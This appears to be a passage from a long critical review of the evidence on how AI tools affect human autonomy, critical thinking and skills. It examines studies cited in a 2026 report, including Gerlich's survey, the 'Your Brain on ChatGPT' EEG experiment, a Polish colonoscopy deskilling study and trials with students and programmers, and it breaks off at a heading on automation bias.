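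Paul Benson raises a difficulty for this test with the example of a student who has absorbed the fashion industry's ideas about beauty. Such ideas can go so deep that she would not have resisted them even if she had known how she acquired them. Christman describes a related infinite regress. If outside influence can distort a person's desires, it can also distort the reflection by which she approves of them, so that reflection needs checking too, and so on. The writer would face this problem if she asked the same chatbot to help her reflect.

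### The problem of measurement

Bengio and colleagues concede that autonomy in interactions with AI has no agreed definition and is difficult to assess in practice. According to *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025), European regulations also often use the concept without a precise, shared definition, although all theories of autonomy recognise a capacity for self-determination.

The 2026 definition also does not specify how much autonomy a person needs. Christman separates basic autonomy, a minimal status that most adults have, from an ideal that few people, if any, reach. He adds that people can have autonomy in general but lack it in one respect, as an addicted smoker may run his life well apart from the cigarettes. A finding that chatbot users fell short of the ideal would be true of nearly everyone, but a finding that they had fallen below the basic level would be alarming and raise the question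 of whether others may make decisions for them.

Researchers mostly measure things other than autonomy. Test scores capture a skill or, at best, part of competence. A pupil may write worse essays unaided and still choose her own goals as well as ever, or keep her marks up while adopting all of a chatbot's opinions. Loneliness scales are even less direct measures of autonomy. A person may be lonely after freely choosing to move abroad for work, or less lonely because of an app he can't put down. Lost skill and loneliness can be serious harms in their own right, but to count them as evidence about autonomy, researchers also have to explain which component of autonomy has suffered and how. Similarly, a study that finds no effect on loneliness does not show that a companion app leaves autonomy intact.

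Questionnaires based on Self-Determination Theory come closer, because they measure whether people experience their actions as their own. But people can be wrong about this. The daughter who became a doctor would have reported that the choice was her own until she learned that her father had lied.

Prunkl proposes testing whether users endorse their decisions when they have the chance to reflect critically on them, since watching their behaviour isn't enough. A trial might randomly assign 400 people who are choosing a pension to use either a chatbot or a printed guide. A month later, the researchers would show each person how the chatbot or guide had presented the options, and ask whether they stood by their choice. People also regret decisions made without AI, so the trial needs the guide group for comparison. If 60 of the 200 chatbot users no longer stood by their choice, compared with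 20 of the 200 guide users, that would be fairly direct evidence of an effect on authenticity. The trial would cover only one kind of decision, and it would miss anyone whom the chatbot had influenced so thoroughly that they still approved of their choice.

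## Handing mental work to AI and the effect on critical thinking

Someone who sets a phone reminder for a dentist's appointment no longer has to keep the date in mind. This is an example of what the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), call cognitive offloading, which they define as using physical action to change a task so that it takes less mental work. The definition covers even small actions, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture.

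Bengio and colleagues cite Risko and Gilbert, but their definition of cognitive offloading also includes a loss of mental engagement, which offloading need not cause. An accountant who lets a spreadsheet add up a column may think just as hard as before, because she has time to ask why travel costs have doubled. Gerlich (2025), another of their sources for the definition, writes in *AI Tools in Society* that offloading does not inherently reduce people's engagement in a task.

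Offloading has costs. In the experiment behind *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, people stored information outside their heads and the researchers secretly altered it. The participants rarely noticed, and they often came to remember inserted information as genuine. A manager who relies on an AI system's meeting notes might likewise remember a promise that nobody made. The long-term costs are less clear. Risko told Technology Networks in 2016 that there was not yet much research on them.

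Offloading is different from deskilling, which is a decline in what a person can do unaided after working with an aid. A waiter who adds up bills on his phone is offloading from the first evening. He is deskilled only if, a year later, he adds worse without the phone than he used to. That may never happen, especially if he still does arithmetic in his head outside work. Researchers can study offloading by watching people use an aid, but to detect deskilling they have to test people without it.

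### Gerlich's survey of 666 people

Michael Gerlich, of SBS Swiss Business School, recruited people in the United Kingdom through social media and analysed 666 of the 669 responses. They answered 23 questions about themselves, their use of AI tools, their offloading and their critical thinking, mostly on a six-point scale. The participants were unusually well educated, as nearly half (323) had a doctorate and another 182 had a master's degree.

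In eight questions on critical thinking, participants rated, for example, how often they evaluate their sources and how confident they are that they can spot fake news. Gerlich drew partly on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which has people work through realistic problems, and sometimes writes as if the participants had taken it. But the published questionnaire contains only self-ratings, with no tasks such as finding the flaw in an argument. A careless reader who glances at a second website may sincerely rate himself higher on comparing sources than a careful reader who knows how often she cuts corners.

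The other questions are also poorly suited to studying chatbots. The question about how often people use AI tools lists virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, so someone who picks films from a streaming service's suggestions could count as a frequent user. The five questions on offloading are about search engines, smartphones and other digital technology, and none mentions AI.

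People who used AI tools more reported offloading more mental work and thinking less critically. Gerlich gives these correlations twice, with different figures. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship between two scores, and 0 means none.

| Pair of scores | Correlation matrix | Later summary |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
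| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

Both versions report a negative correlation between AI use and critical thinking scores, but they differ widely on its strength. Differences in AI use would statistically account for about 24 per cent of the variation in scores if the correlation is −0.49, and 46 per cent if it is −0.68.

In a September 2025 *Correction*, Gerlich (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another and stated that the scientific conclusions were unaffected. Some problems remain. The new table covers how often people do demanding thinking outside AI tools, yet its main figures for education and gender match those in the table on critical thinking scores, which is supposed to cover something different. Gerlich presents the critical thinking table as a comparison between levels of AI use, but it has no row for AI use. These problems are a reason not to put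 much weight on the exact numbers, though they don't show that the correlation is false.

Age could explain part of the correlation. The youngest participants used AI most and scored lowest on critical thinking. AI may have weakened their thinking, or people may become more careful with sources as they get older. Gerlich ran a regression, which estimates how critical thinking varies with AI use when other factors are held constant, and describes it as controlling for demographic variables. However, the published list of factors includes education but not age.

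### What the mediation analysis shows

Gerlich argues that AI use lowers critical thinking by leading people to offload mental work. To support this, Gerlich used a mediation analysis, which divides the association between two variables into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that doesn't.

In this method, the researcher first estimates how much offloading rises with AI use, then how much critical thinking falls as offloading rises among people who use AI equally often. Multiplying the two estimates gives the "indirect effect", and the rest of the overall association, or "total effect", is the "direct effect". Gerlich found a total effect of −0.42, made up of an indirect effect of −0.25 and a direct effect of −0.17, so offloading accounts for about 60 per cent of the association.

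The word "effect" makes this sound like a discovery about causes, but the researcher chooses the order of the three variables before doing any sums. Suppose the truth is the reverse of Gerlich's explanation, so that people who dislike weighing evidence look up answers instead of working them out, and end up using AI more as a result. The same method can be applied to this story with the correlations from Gerlich's later summary:

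- In Gerlich's order, the indirect effect is 0.72 × −0.54, or −0.39. That is 57 per cent of the total of −0.68.
- In the reverse order, it is −0.75 × 0.48, or −0.36, which is 53 per cent of the same total.

Offloading looks like an important link in both models, and both reproduce the correlations exactly. Gerlich questioned people only once, so the analysis gives no reason to favour either model.

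Gerlich acknowledges that the study relies on self-reports and that its sample may be biased, and calls for experiments and for studies that follow people over several years. Gerlich also writes that the analyses "demonstrate that high AI tool usage negatively impacts critical thinking", but they do not establish that effect.

### The essay-writing experiment

An experiment avoids the problem that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, randomly assigned 54 people from five universities around Boston to three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as their only source, another could use websites and Google without AI answers, and the third had no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions, with 20 minutes for each, on questions such as whether people should always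 think before they speak.

Participants wore 32-electrode electroencephalography (EEG) headsets, which recorded their brains' electrical activity. The researchers used the recordings to estimate connectivity, or how strongly activity in different brain areas was statistically linked. Connectivity was strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays, and 15 of the 18 failed to quote correctly from what they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

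It is less surprising that participants couldn't quote their essays if they hadn't really written them. The blog post *Seriously?* cites the researchers' own breakdown of participants' requests to ChatGPT. They asked it to write the essay 97 times and asked for guidance or clarification, the next most common request, 43 times. The experiment is therefore better evidence about having a chatbot write an essay than about using one to test an argument or find a counterexample.

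Poor recall of one essay does not show a lasting loss of ability, but the fourth session came closer to testing for one. Eighteen participants returned and wrote again on a topic they had chosen earlier. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and those who had worked without tools now used it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than the group without tools had reached by its third session. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that they were under-engaged, and called the possible long-term harm from relying on AI "cognitive debt".

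But this compares people writing unaided for the first time in the study with people doing it for the third time. Connectivity in the group without tools had risen over the sessions, and the former ChatGPT users had higher connectivity than that group did at the start. The former ChatGPT users may have had less practice at writing unaided in a headset. Human teachers also gave their essays relatively high marks. A better comparison would have included people who wrote without tools in all four sessions.

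Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also object that Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes without making clear how they corrected for running so many. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, 1,000 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about 50 "significant" results by chance.

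Their strongest objection is that if delegating more work creates more cognitive debt, people who used Google should have been worse at quoting their essays than people with no tools, but they weren't. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity may reflect a shift of attention, a change of strategy or weaker motivation. Weaker motivation is plausible because, as sceptics told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the essays didn't affect anyone's college admission.

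Kosmyna had already conceded some of this when the paper came out in June 2025. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, she explains that more connectivity isn't necessarily good, since it can also indicate inefficient thinking or overload, and that the study can't show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think in the long term. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists not to write that chatbots make people "dumb" or cause "harm".

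The original paper was less cautious. It refers to "a likely decrease in learning skills", which the project page, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, changes to "any potential changes in learning skills". Kosmyna told Time that she released the paper before peer review because she feared that some policymaker would introduce "GPT kindergarten". Her fear may be reasonable, but the experiment did not include young children, since its youngest participant was 18.

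### Research on students and the wording of the 2026 report

Bengio and colleagues also cite a systematic review of 14 articles on students and chatbots, chosen by fixed rules rather than the reviewers' preferences. The review concludes that AI tools save time and improve writing but often reduce critical and analytical thinking, especially among students who depend on them too much.

Much of the underlying evidence consists of opinions about what AI might do. In one article, 245 Indonesian undergraduates answered questions about writing with AI, and 75 per cent of the responses raised a possible loss of critical thinking. Other articles report interviews with teachers or discuss the risks in general terms. The review also appears to describe the same survey of 327 researchers in the Philippines twice, under different authors' names. Such articles show that students and teachers are worried,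 which matters to a school, but their fears may be wrong.

In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that reliance on AI "can weaken critical thinking skills". In the section itself, they write that it "may" do so and call the research nascent. "May" fits the evidence better, because "can" implies that the effect has been shown to occur. Showing that would require measuring critical thinking skills and finding them weaker because of AI. Gerlich measured self-reported habits, Kosmyna and colleagues measured connectivity and recall, and the review mostly collected concerns.

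The section describes Gerlich's survey result more accurately than Gerlich does, as a finding about "a self-assessment scale related to critical-thinking behaviours". Bengio and colleagues cite all three sources, along with a paper on the decay of skills, for "potential long-term effects" on thinking, but Gerlich surveyed people only once, and Kosmyna and colleagues followed their participants for at most four sessions over four months. Bengio and colleagues also call for further studies "supporting these findings", although nobody yet knows whether further studies will support them.

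### Effort while using AI

More recent research shows more clearly what people do while using the tool, though much of it still relies on self-reports. Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers in 2025 and found that many reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

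For *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students. They suggest that trust and routine use could start a "cognitive debt cycle". For example, a student might ask a chatbot to find the bugs in her first ten programs. Having had little practice, she finds the eleventh harder than it should be and asks again. By the exam she may have no realistic alternative to the chatbot. Each decision was sensible given her skill at the time, so she would find the cycle hard to notice. The researchers present the cycle as a possibility, which only a longitudinal study could confirm.

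The word "debt" in "cognitive debt" comes from software, where programmers who ship untidy code to save time have to do extra work later. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) shows that researchers now use the term for different things, including a team's fading shared understanding of its own program. It also describes Ahmad's study of 621 student diaries, which found students accepting code without understanding how it worked. This is evidence of offloading, because a student who submits working code she can't explain has skipped the thinking, whether or not her skills later decline.

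*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on how much thinking they hand to AI, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. Unlike self-reports, these records don't depend on students' memory or honesty. The time students spent on problems they could hand to AI fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, though other changes in those years could have contributed.

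Students can sometimes learn as much in less time. A student who used to spend 40 minutes on a problem, 30 of them stuck on a confusing instruction, may learn as much in ten minutes if a chatbot explains the instruction. She learns much less if she spends the ten minutes copying the answer. The log would show the same drop in time in both cases, and only a later test without the chatbot could distinguish them. In the tutoring data, the students did worse on later supervised questions.

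### Teaching AI literacy

Bengio and colleagues mention AI literacy, roughly the ability to use AI tools effectively and beneficially, as a possible remedy. They suggest it could let students gain from automation without sacrificing their intellectual development. For a pupil, this might mean learning to draft an argument before asking a chatbot to criticize it, or to check a reference before using it.

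Their source for the suggestion is Gerlich, who recommends such teaching but didn't test it. The closest thing to a test in Gerlich's survey is a comparison by level of education. Gerlich reports that the link between AI use and lower critical thinking was weaker among better-educated people, but the difference is tiny. The coefficient for AI use is −1.76, and each step up in education offsets it by 0.02, so going from "some college" to a doctorate would offset it by 0.06. A good course in AI literacy might do more than general education, but this is hardly evidence that it would.

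The other works that Bengio and colleagues cite on AI literacy define it, argue for it or survey people's attitudes and experiences. None compares the critical thinking of students who took a course with that of similar students who didn't. One discouraging sign is that Qazi and colleagues found that doctors with AI training were still swayed by a chatbot's wrong advice. Experience doesn't seem to replace teaching. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, students did not automatically use AI more responsibly as they advanced in their studies or gained experience with it.

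The timing of AI use may also matter. In the essay experiment, people who first wrote without tools and then switched to ChatGPT showed higher brain connectivity than regular ChatGPT users, and asked it for information more often. Kosmyna told Scientific American that this could bear on when to introduce AI to learners. A teacher could easily try this by having pupils write the first draft by hand. But the result comes from a handful of people rewriting essays, so it is only a reason to run a proper trial.

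A course in AI literacy helps people who misjudge what a chatbot does to their learning, but even a good course would not make delegating less convenient. A student with an essay due at midnight may know that she would learn more by writing it herself, and still give it to a chatbot because she wants to go to bed.

Forcing people to work without AI would address overreliance, but Bengio and colleagues object that it also removes some of the benefit of having AI. The strength of this objection depends on what the work is for. An insurance company needs a letter to send to a customer, and it pays for the extra time if a clerk has to write it unaided. A school sets an essay on loyalty so that the pupil will do the thinking, which doesn't happen if a chatbot does it instead. The case for limits on AI is therefore much stronger in a classroom than in an office, except where the office also relies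 on its staff to stay in practice.

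## Skill when the AI is taken away

An office that needs its staff to stay in practice can test whether they have only by taking the AI away for a while. Suppose a translation agency does this and two of its translators do badly. One is 50 and could once have translated the test contract easily, so she has deskilled. The other is 23, has used AI since his first day and never acquired the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling" and uses "mis-skilling" for people who absorb an AI's errors. The older translator may need only a refresher, while the younger one needs teaching. Both may have been unaware of the problem, because their work with the AI was as good as ever.

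Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* how AI assistance could erode people's skills. Skills fade when people don't use them, and skills that depend mainly on thinking fade more than physical ones. People who keep doing a job can still lose practice when an aid takes over part of the work. The paper cites a test of pilots who had trained to fly manually but spent most of their careers using autopilot. The pilots were rusty but largely sound at scanning the instruments and handling the controls. They had far more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments.

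Macnamara and colleagues expect AI to cause larger losses of skill than an autopilot does, because it takes over more of the reasoning. They also expect people to overlook these losses. A surgeon who operates every day with an AI guiding her sees only successful operations, so she may not notice that she is out of practice, as she would after a year without operating. Learners may likewise mistake good results with the AI for understanding.

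These claims were theoretical, because in 2024 Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. They relied instead on the example of autopilots and on studies of unused skills. They also accepted that losing a skill may not matter in fields where AI becomes nearly perfect.

### The colonoscopy study

Bengio and colleagues' main example of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the inside of the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen.

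The system is narrow AI because it does only that one job, and doctors use it differently from a chatbot. Its marks appear automatically while the doctor is looking, whereas a chatbot user decides which tasks to hand over and can ask for an explanation. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about chatbots.

After the centres introduced the system, they used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre to allow time for the doctors to get used to it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed them all. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

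| Colonoscopies without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number performed | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma or cancer | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The adenoma detection rate in the second row, a standard measure of a doctor's performance, fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the data are compatible with a small fall or a very large one. None of the differences in the later rows is statistically significant.

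Bengio and colleagues write that the doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was "approximately 6% lower". The drop was about 6 percentage points from an earlier rate of 28.4 per cent, which is a relative fall of about 21 per cent, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also calculates. Read literally, the report's wording makes the drop look much smaller, as if a doctor who used to find 100 tumours would now find 94.

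"Ability to detect tumours", on the other hand, is too strong. An adenoma is technically a benign tumour, but the word "tumour" will make many readers think of cancer, and the doctors found no fewer cancers than before. The detection rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas. Suppose 40 of a doctor's 100 patients have one and she finds it in 70 per cent of them. Her detection rate is 28 per cent. If only 32 of her next 100 patients have one and she is just as good at finding it, her rate drops to about 22 per cent.

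Bengio and colleagues also get the timing slightly wrong. They describe the drop as following several months of exposure to AI, but the "after" figures average roughly the first three months, when many of the doctors had used the system for only a few weeks.

### Other explanations for the fall

After the AI was introduced, 45 per cent of patients were men, up from 38 per cent, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. The patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower than before. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study lacks data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

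The number of these diagnostic colonoscopies also rose, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors weren't necessarily much busier, since they no longer had screening patients to examine. But the waiting-list patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could have distorted the result.

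Luck may explain part of the fall. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest drop, 12.1 percentage points. If that initial rate reflected an unusually good few months, it would probably have fallen anyway. However, the rate fell at all four centres.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over so short a time for reasons unrelated to AI. This is reasonable, but the doctors' experience and the short period also make deskilling more surprising. Lack of practice is an especially weak explanation, because the doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, only 18 per cent fewer than in the first. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that people who get used to an aid become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors may have kept their skill but stopped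 making full use of it.

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those 734 colonoscopies, lower than the 28.4 per cent before they had the system, though the difference could be due to chance. In 20 earlier randomised trials, this kind of AI had raised the rate by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them had become worse at working without AI. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would also have been lower both with and without AI. Data from a similar centre that had no AI in those months would have helped to show which explanation is right.

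In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that the fall is real but interpret it as "skill reallocation". Doctors with a reliable aid may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse, so they recommend regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials must now determine whether the effect is real.

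Later research hasn't confirmed the deskilling finding. The literature search in *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling in doctors. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the studies inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found doctors neither better nor worse. Results may be hard to compare because researchers don't all measure the same thing. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, as Norway's national registry does.

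### Trials with students and programmers

Randomised trials avoid the problem of changing patients, and several have tested people straight after taking a chatbot away. Most involve people learning something new, so they tell us more about failing to acquire a skill than about losing one.

In the Anthropic study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half had a chatbot that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin report that the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower, but they mean percentage points. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives the averages as 50 and 67 per cent, a relative difference of about a quarter. The chatbot group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

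Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the chatbot users by how they had worked:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
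| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |

Programmers who used AI and tried to understand the code did about as well as the group without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny and the programmers chose how to work, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants used a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Those who had used it skipped more of these problems and solved 57 per cent of them, compared with 74 per cent in the control group.

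Liu and colleagues noticed that their check for excluding people who couldn't solve the easy problems was flawed, because weak participants with a chatbot could pass it by copying answers. In a second experiment they tested everyone before providing the chatbot. The gap shrank, with the chatbot group solving 71 per cent of the problems and the control group 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. People who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Those who had the chatbot but reported not using it solved 89 per cent, well above the control group. An unused chatbot is unlikely to have improved their skill with fractions, so at least some of the differences between these groups probably reflect differences between the people in them.

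The best-known trial in schools, by Bastani and colleagues, involved about 1,000 pupils in Turkish high schools. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved their results in maths practice by 48 per cent but reduced their unaided exam scores by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints written by teachers did less harm.

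Other trials have found that AI helps students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes studying an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, though some of this lead may come from cheating, as more of them broke the test's rules. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, they were still 3.9 points ahead, but that gap could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to lift a student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. Many experiments test specially designed tutors, however, so the average may overstate the benefit of an ordinary chatbot.

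Other results are close to zero. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could pay a small price for an AI's help. Afterwards all the groups were equally accurate, but people who'd had the cheapest help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who'd had none. All the groups had improved since the start, so the AI may have slowed their learning, but it didn't deskill them. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025), students who used ChatGPT or Google for simpler tasks did better at first than textbook users, but this advantage had disappeared three weeks later.

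Differences in time spent partly explain the mixed results. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time, and students with AI spent more of it reading and searching and less of it writing. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), by contrast, students without ChatGPT spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks as those with it. The students without ChatGPT wrote worse code but remembered more of the material, both immediately and at a later test.

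How people use the AI matters too. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners away from having the AI do the work, for example by giving them a tutor that withheld answers. This improved later test scores in four of the six.

What people already know may also make a difference. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. But according to Contractor and Reyes, adults with less education kept some of their gains in the experiment behind *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). After losing access to the AI, participants had to explain the cause of a business problem to an imaginary boss.

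### Whether people notice

Two studies give little support to Macnamara and colleagues' prediction that learners would be unaware of the problem. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers with the chatbot reported learning less than the others did, and they had in fact learned less. Contractor and Reyes asked students to estimate how much AI had changed their score in the second test. Students who had been allowed to use AI estimated 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9. Those who had not used it estimated that it would have raised their score by 25.5 points.

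The participants in these trials were judging a single recent session. A surgeon whose skill fades over five years has a harder judgment to make, and none of the trials tested anything similar.

Teachers and managers are easier to mislead, because they often see only the finished work. In the trial with programming students, those with ChatGPT averaged 89 per cent for their code and the others 69 per cent, so a lecturer who marked only the code would have wrongly judged the ChatGPT group the better learners. Wu and colleagues likewise found that people's results with AI led to overestimates of how well they would do without it.

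### Adjustment or lasting change

Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether such drops are short-term adjustments to a new tool or lasting changes. A driver whose satnav fails may miss two exits and then find his way without trouble the next day. If he still gets lost after a month without it, his loss of skill is more lasting.

Most of the trials can't distinguish a loss of skill from a lapse in effort or attention. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of taking away the chatbot, and paid them the same whether or not they solved the problems. Some may have been annoyed at losing the chatbot and stopped trying. Budzyń and colleagues' data end while the centres were still using the AI, so nobody knows whether the doctors' detection rate would have recovered after a few weeks without it. If the cause was a lapse in attention, the rate might well have recovered.

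The question is pressing for children because they have fewer skills to begin with. A doctor who has lost some of her skill can compare her results with her old ones, but a boy who never properly learns fractions has no earlier level to return to. He will also struggle with algebra, which depends on fractions.

Two studies have followed students for long enough to offer some evidence. In one, a ten-year analysis of maths tutoring records, Rismanchian and colleagues compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require handling a graph on the screen. In the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 31 per cent in high school, 27 per cent in college and 9 per cent in middle school. It didn't detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who probably had less access to chatbots.

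In supervised tests, college students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. For a student who would have got 60 per cent right, that means a score of about 53 per cent. The 25 per cent estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 44 per cent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent, which is hard to explain except by students using AI.

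*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* explains that the pupils discovered AI on their own at different times, so the researchers could compare score changes among pupils who had started using it and those who hadn't. Homework scores rose by 18 per cent, but scores in monthly exams without AI fell by 20 per cent within six months. Scores fell by 18 per cent in high school entrance exams and by 24 per cent in college entrance exams, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

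If the pupils had only been adjusting to a new tool, their scores should have recovered over those two years, so this is the best evidence so far that the decline is more than a brief dip. It doesn't show that the damage is permanent, because the pupils were still using AI. The researchers also didn't decide who used it, so a pupil who was losing interest in school might have turned to AI for that reason, and his marks would have fallen anyway. Contractor and Reyes add that the losses were concentrated among pupils who rushed their homework, while AI users who spent as long on it as other pupils scored just as well in exams.

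*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled trials can measure learning but are small, while AI companies' usage data cover vast numbers of people but don't show what they have learned. Public records of practice can help a little. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 competitive programmers and found that those whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved more slowly, except among those linked to elite contests. However, this may be because weaker programmers rely on AI more.

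To answer the question, a study would need to assign the AI at random, run for years, and then remove the AI for long enough to see who recovers. Suppose researchers randomly divide 60 schools into three groups. For two years, pupils do their maths homework with an ordinary chatbot, with one that gives only hints, or with none. Everyone takes the same unaided test at the start and after each term. All the schools then stop using chatbots for homework for one more term. If pupils who had the ordinary chatbot were ten marks behind and catch up by the end of that term, they were mostly adjusting to working without it. If they are still nine marks behind, the change is much more serious, and the researchers could then measure how much extra teaching closes the gap.

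The hard part would be keeping the third group away from AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, on tasks that lasted about an hour. This trial would need teenagers with phones to avoid it for two years. Many pupils in the comparison group would use chatbots too, so the trial would understate the effect.

Hospitals could run such a trial more easily, since they control when the system is on. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each group of doctors works both with and without AI but in a different order. To detect a lasting change, the researchers would have to leave the AI off for several months after the doctors had used it and keep recording what the doctors found. During those months, some patients would go without a tool that might have found their adenomas.

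## Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs. It causes harm while people are using an AI system, whereas deskilling becomes visible when they lose access to it. For example, a doctor who has kept all her skill may still repeat an AI's mistake. Bengio and colleagues see automation bias as a threat to competence because it discourages people from reasoning and checking for themselves.

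In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into omission errors and commission errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system failed to flag it. They make a commission error when they follow wrong advice without checking it, or in spite of other evidence. For example, a pharmacist makes an omission error if her software fails to warn her about a dangerous combination of drugs and she hands over the pills. She makes a commission error if the software tells her to double a child's dose and she does so, even though the doctor's letter beside her gives the right dose.

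Both omission and commission errors have contributed to real accidents. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the company's system made no allowance for jaywalkers. The police called the crash "entirely avoidable" if the driver had paid more attention to the road. The Patriot missile accidents of 2003, which killed three people, were closer to commission errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces them partly to faulty automated identification of aircraft and partly to an organisation that accepted the automated settings by default.

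### Complacency, justified trust and algorithm aversion

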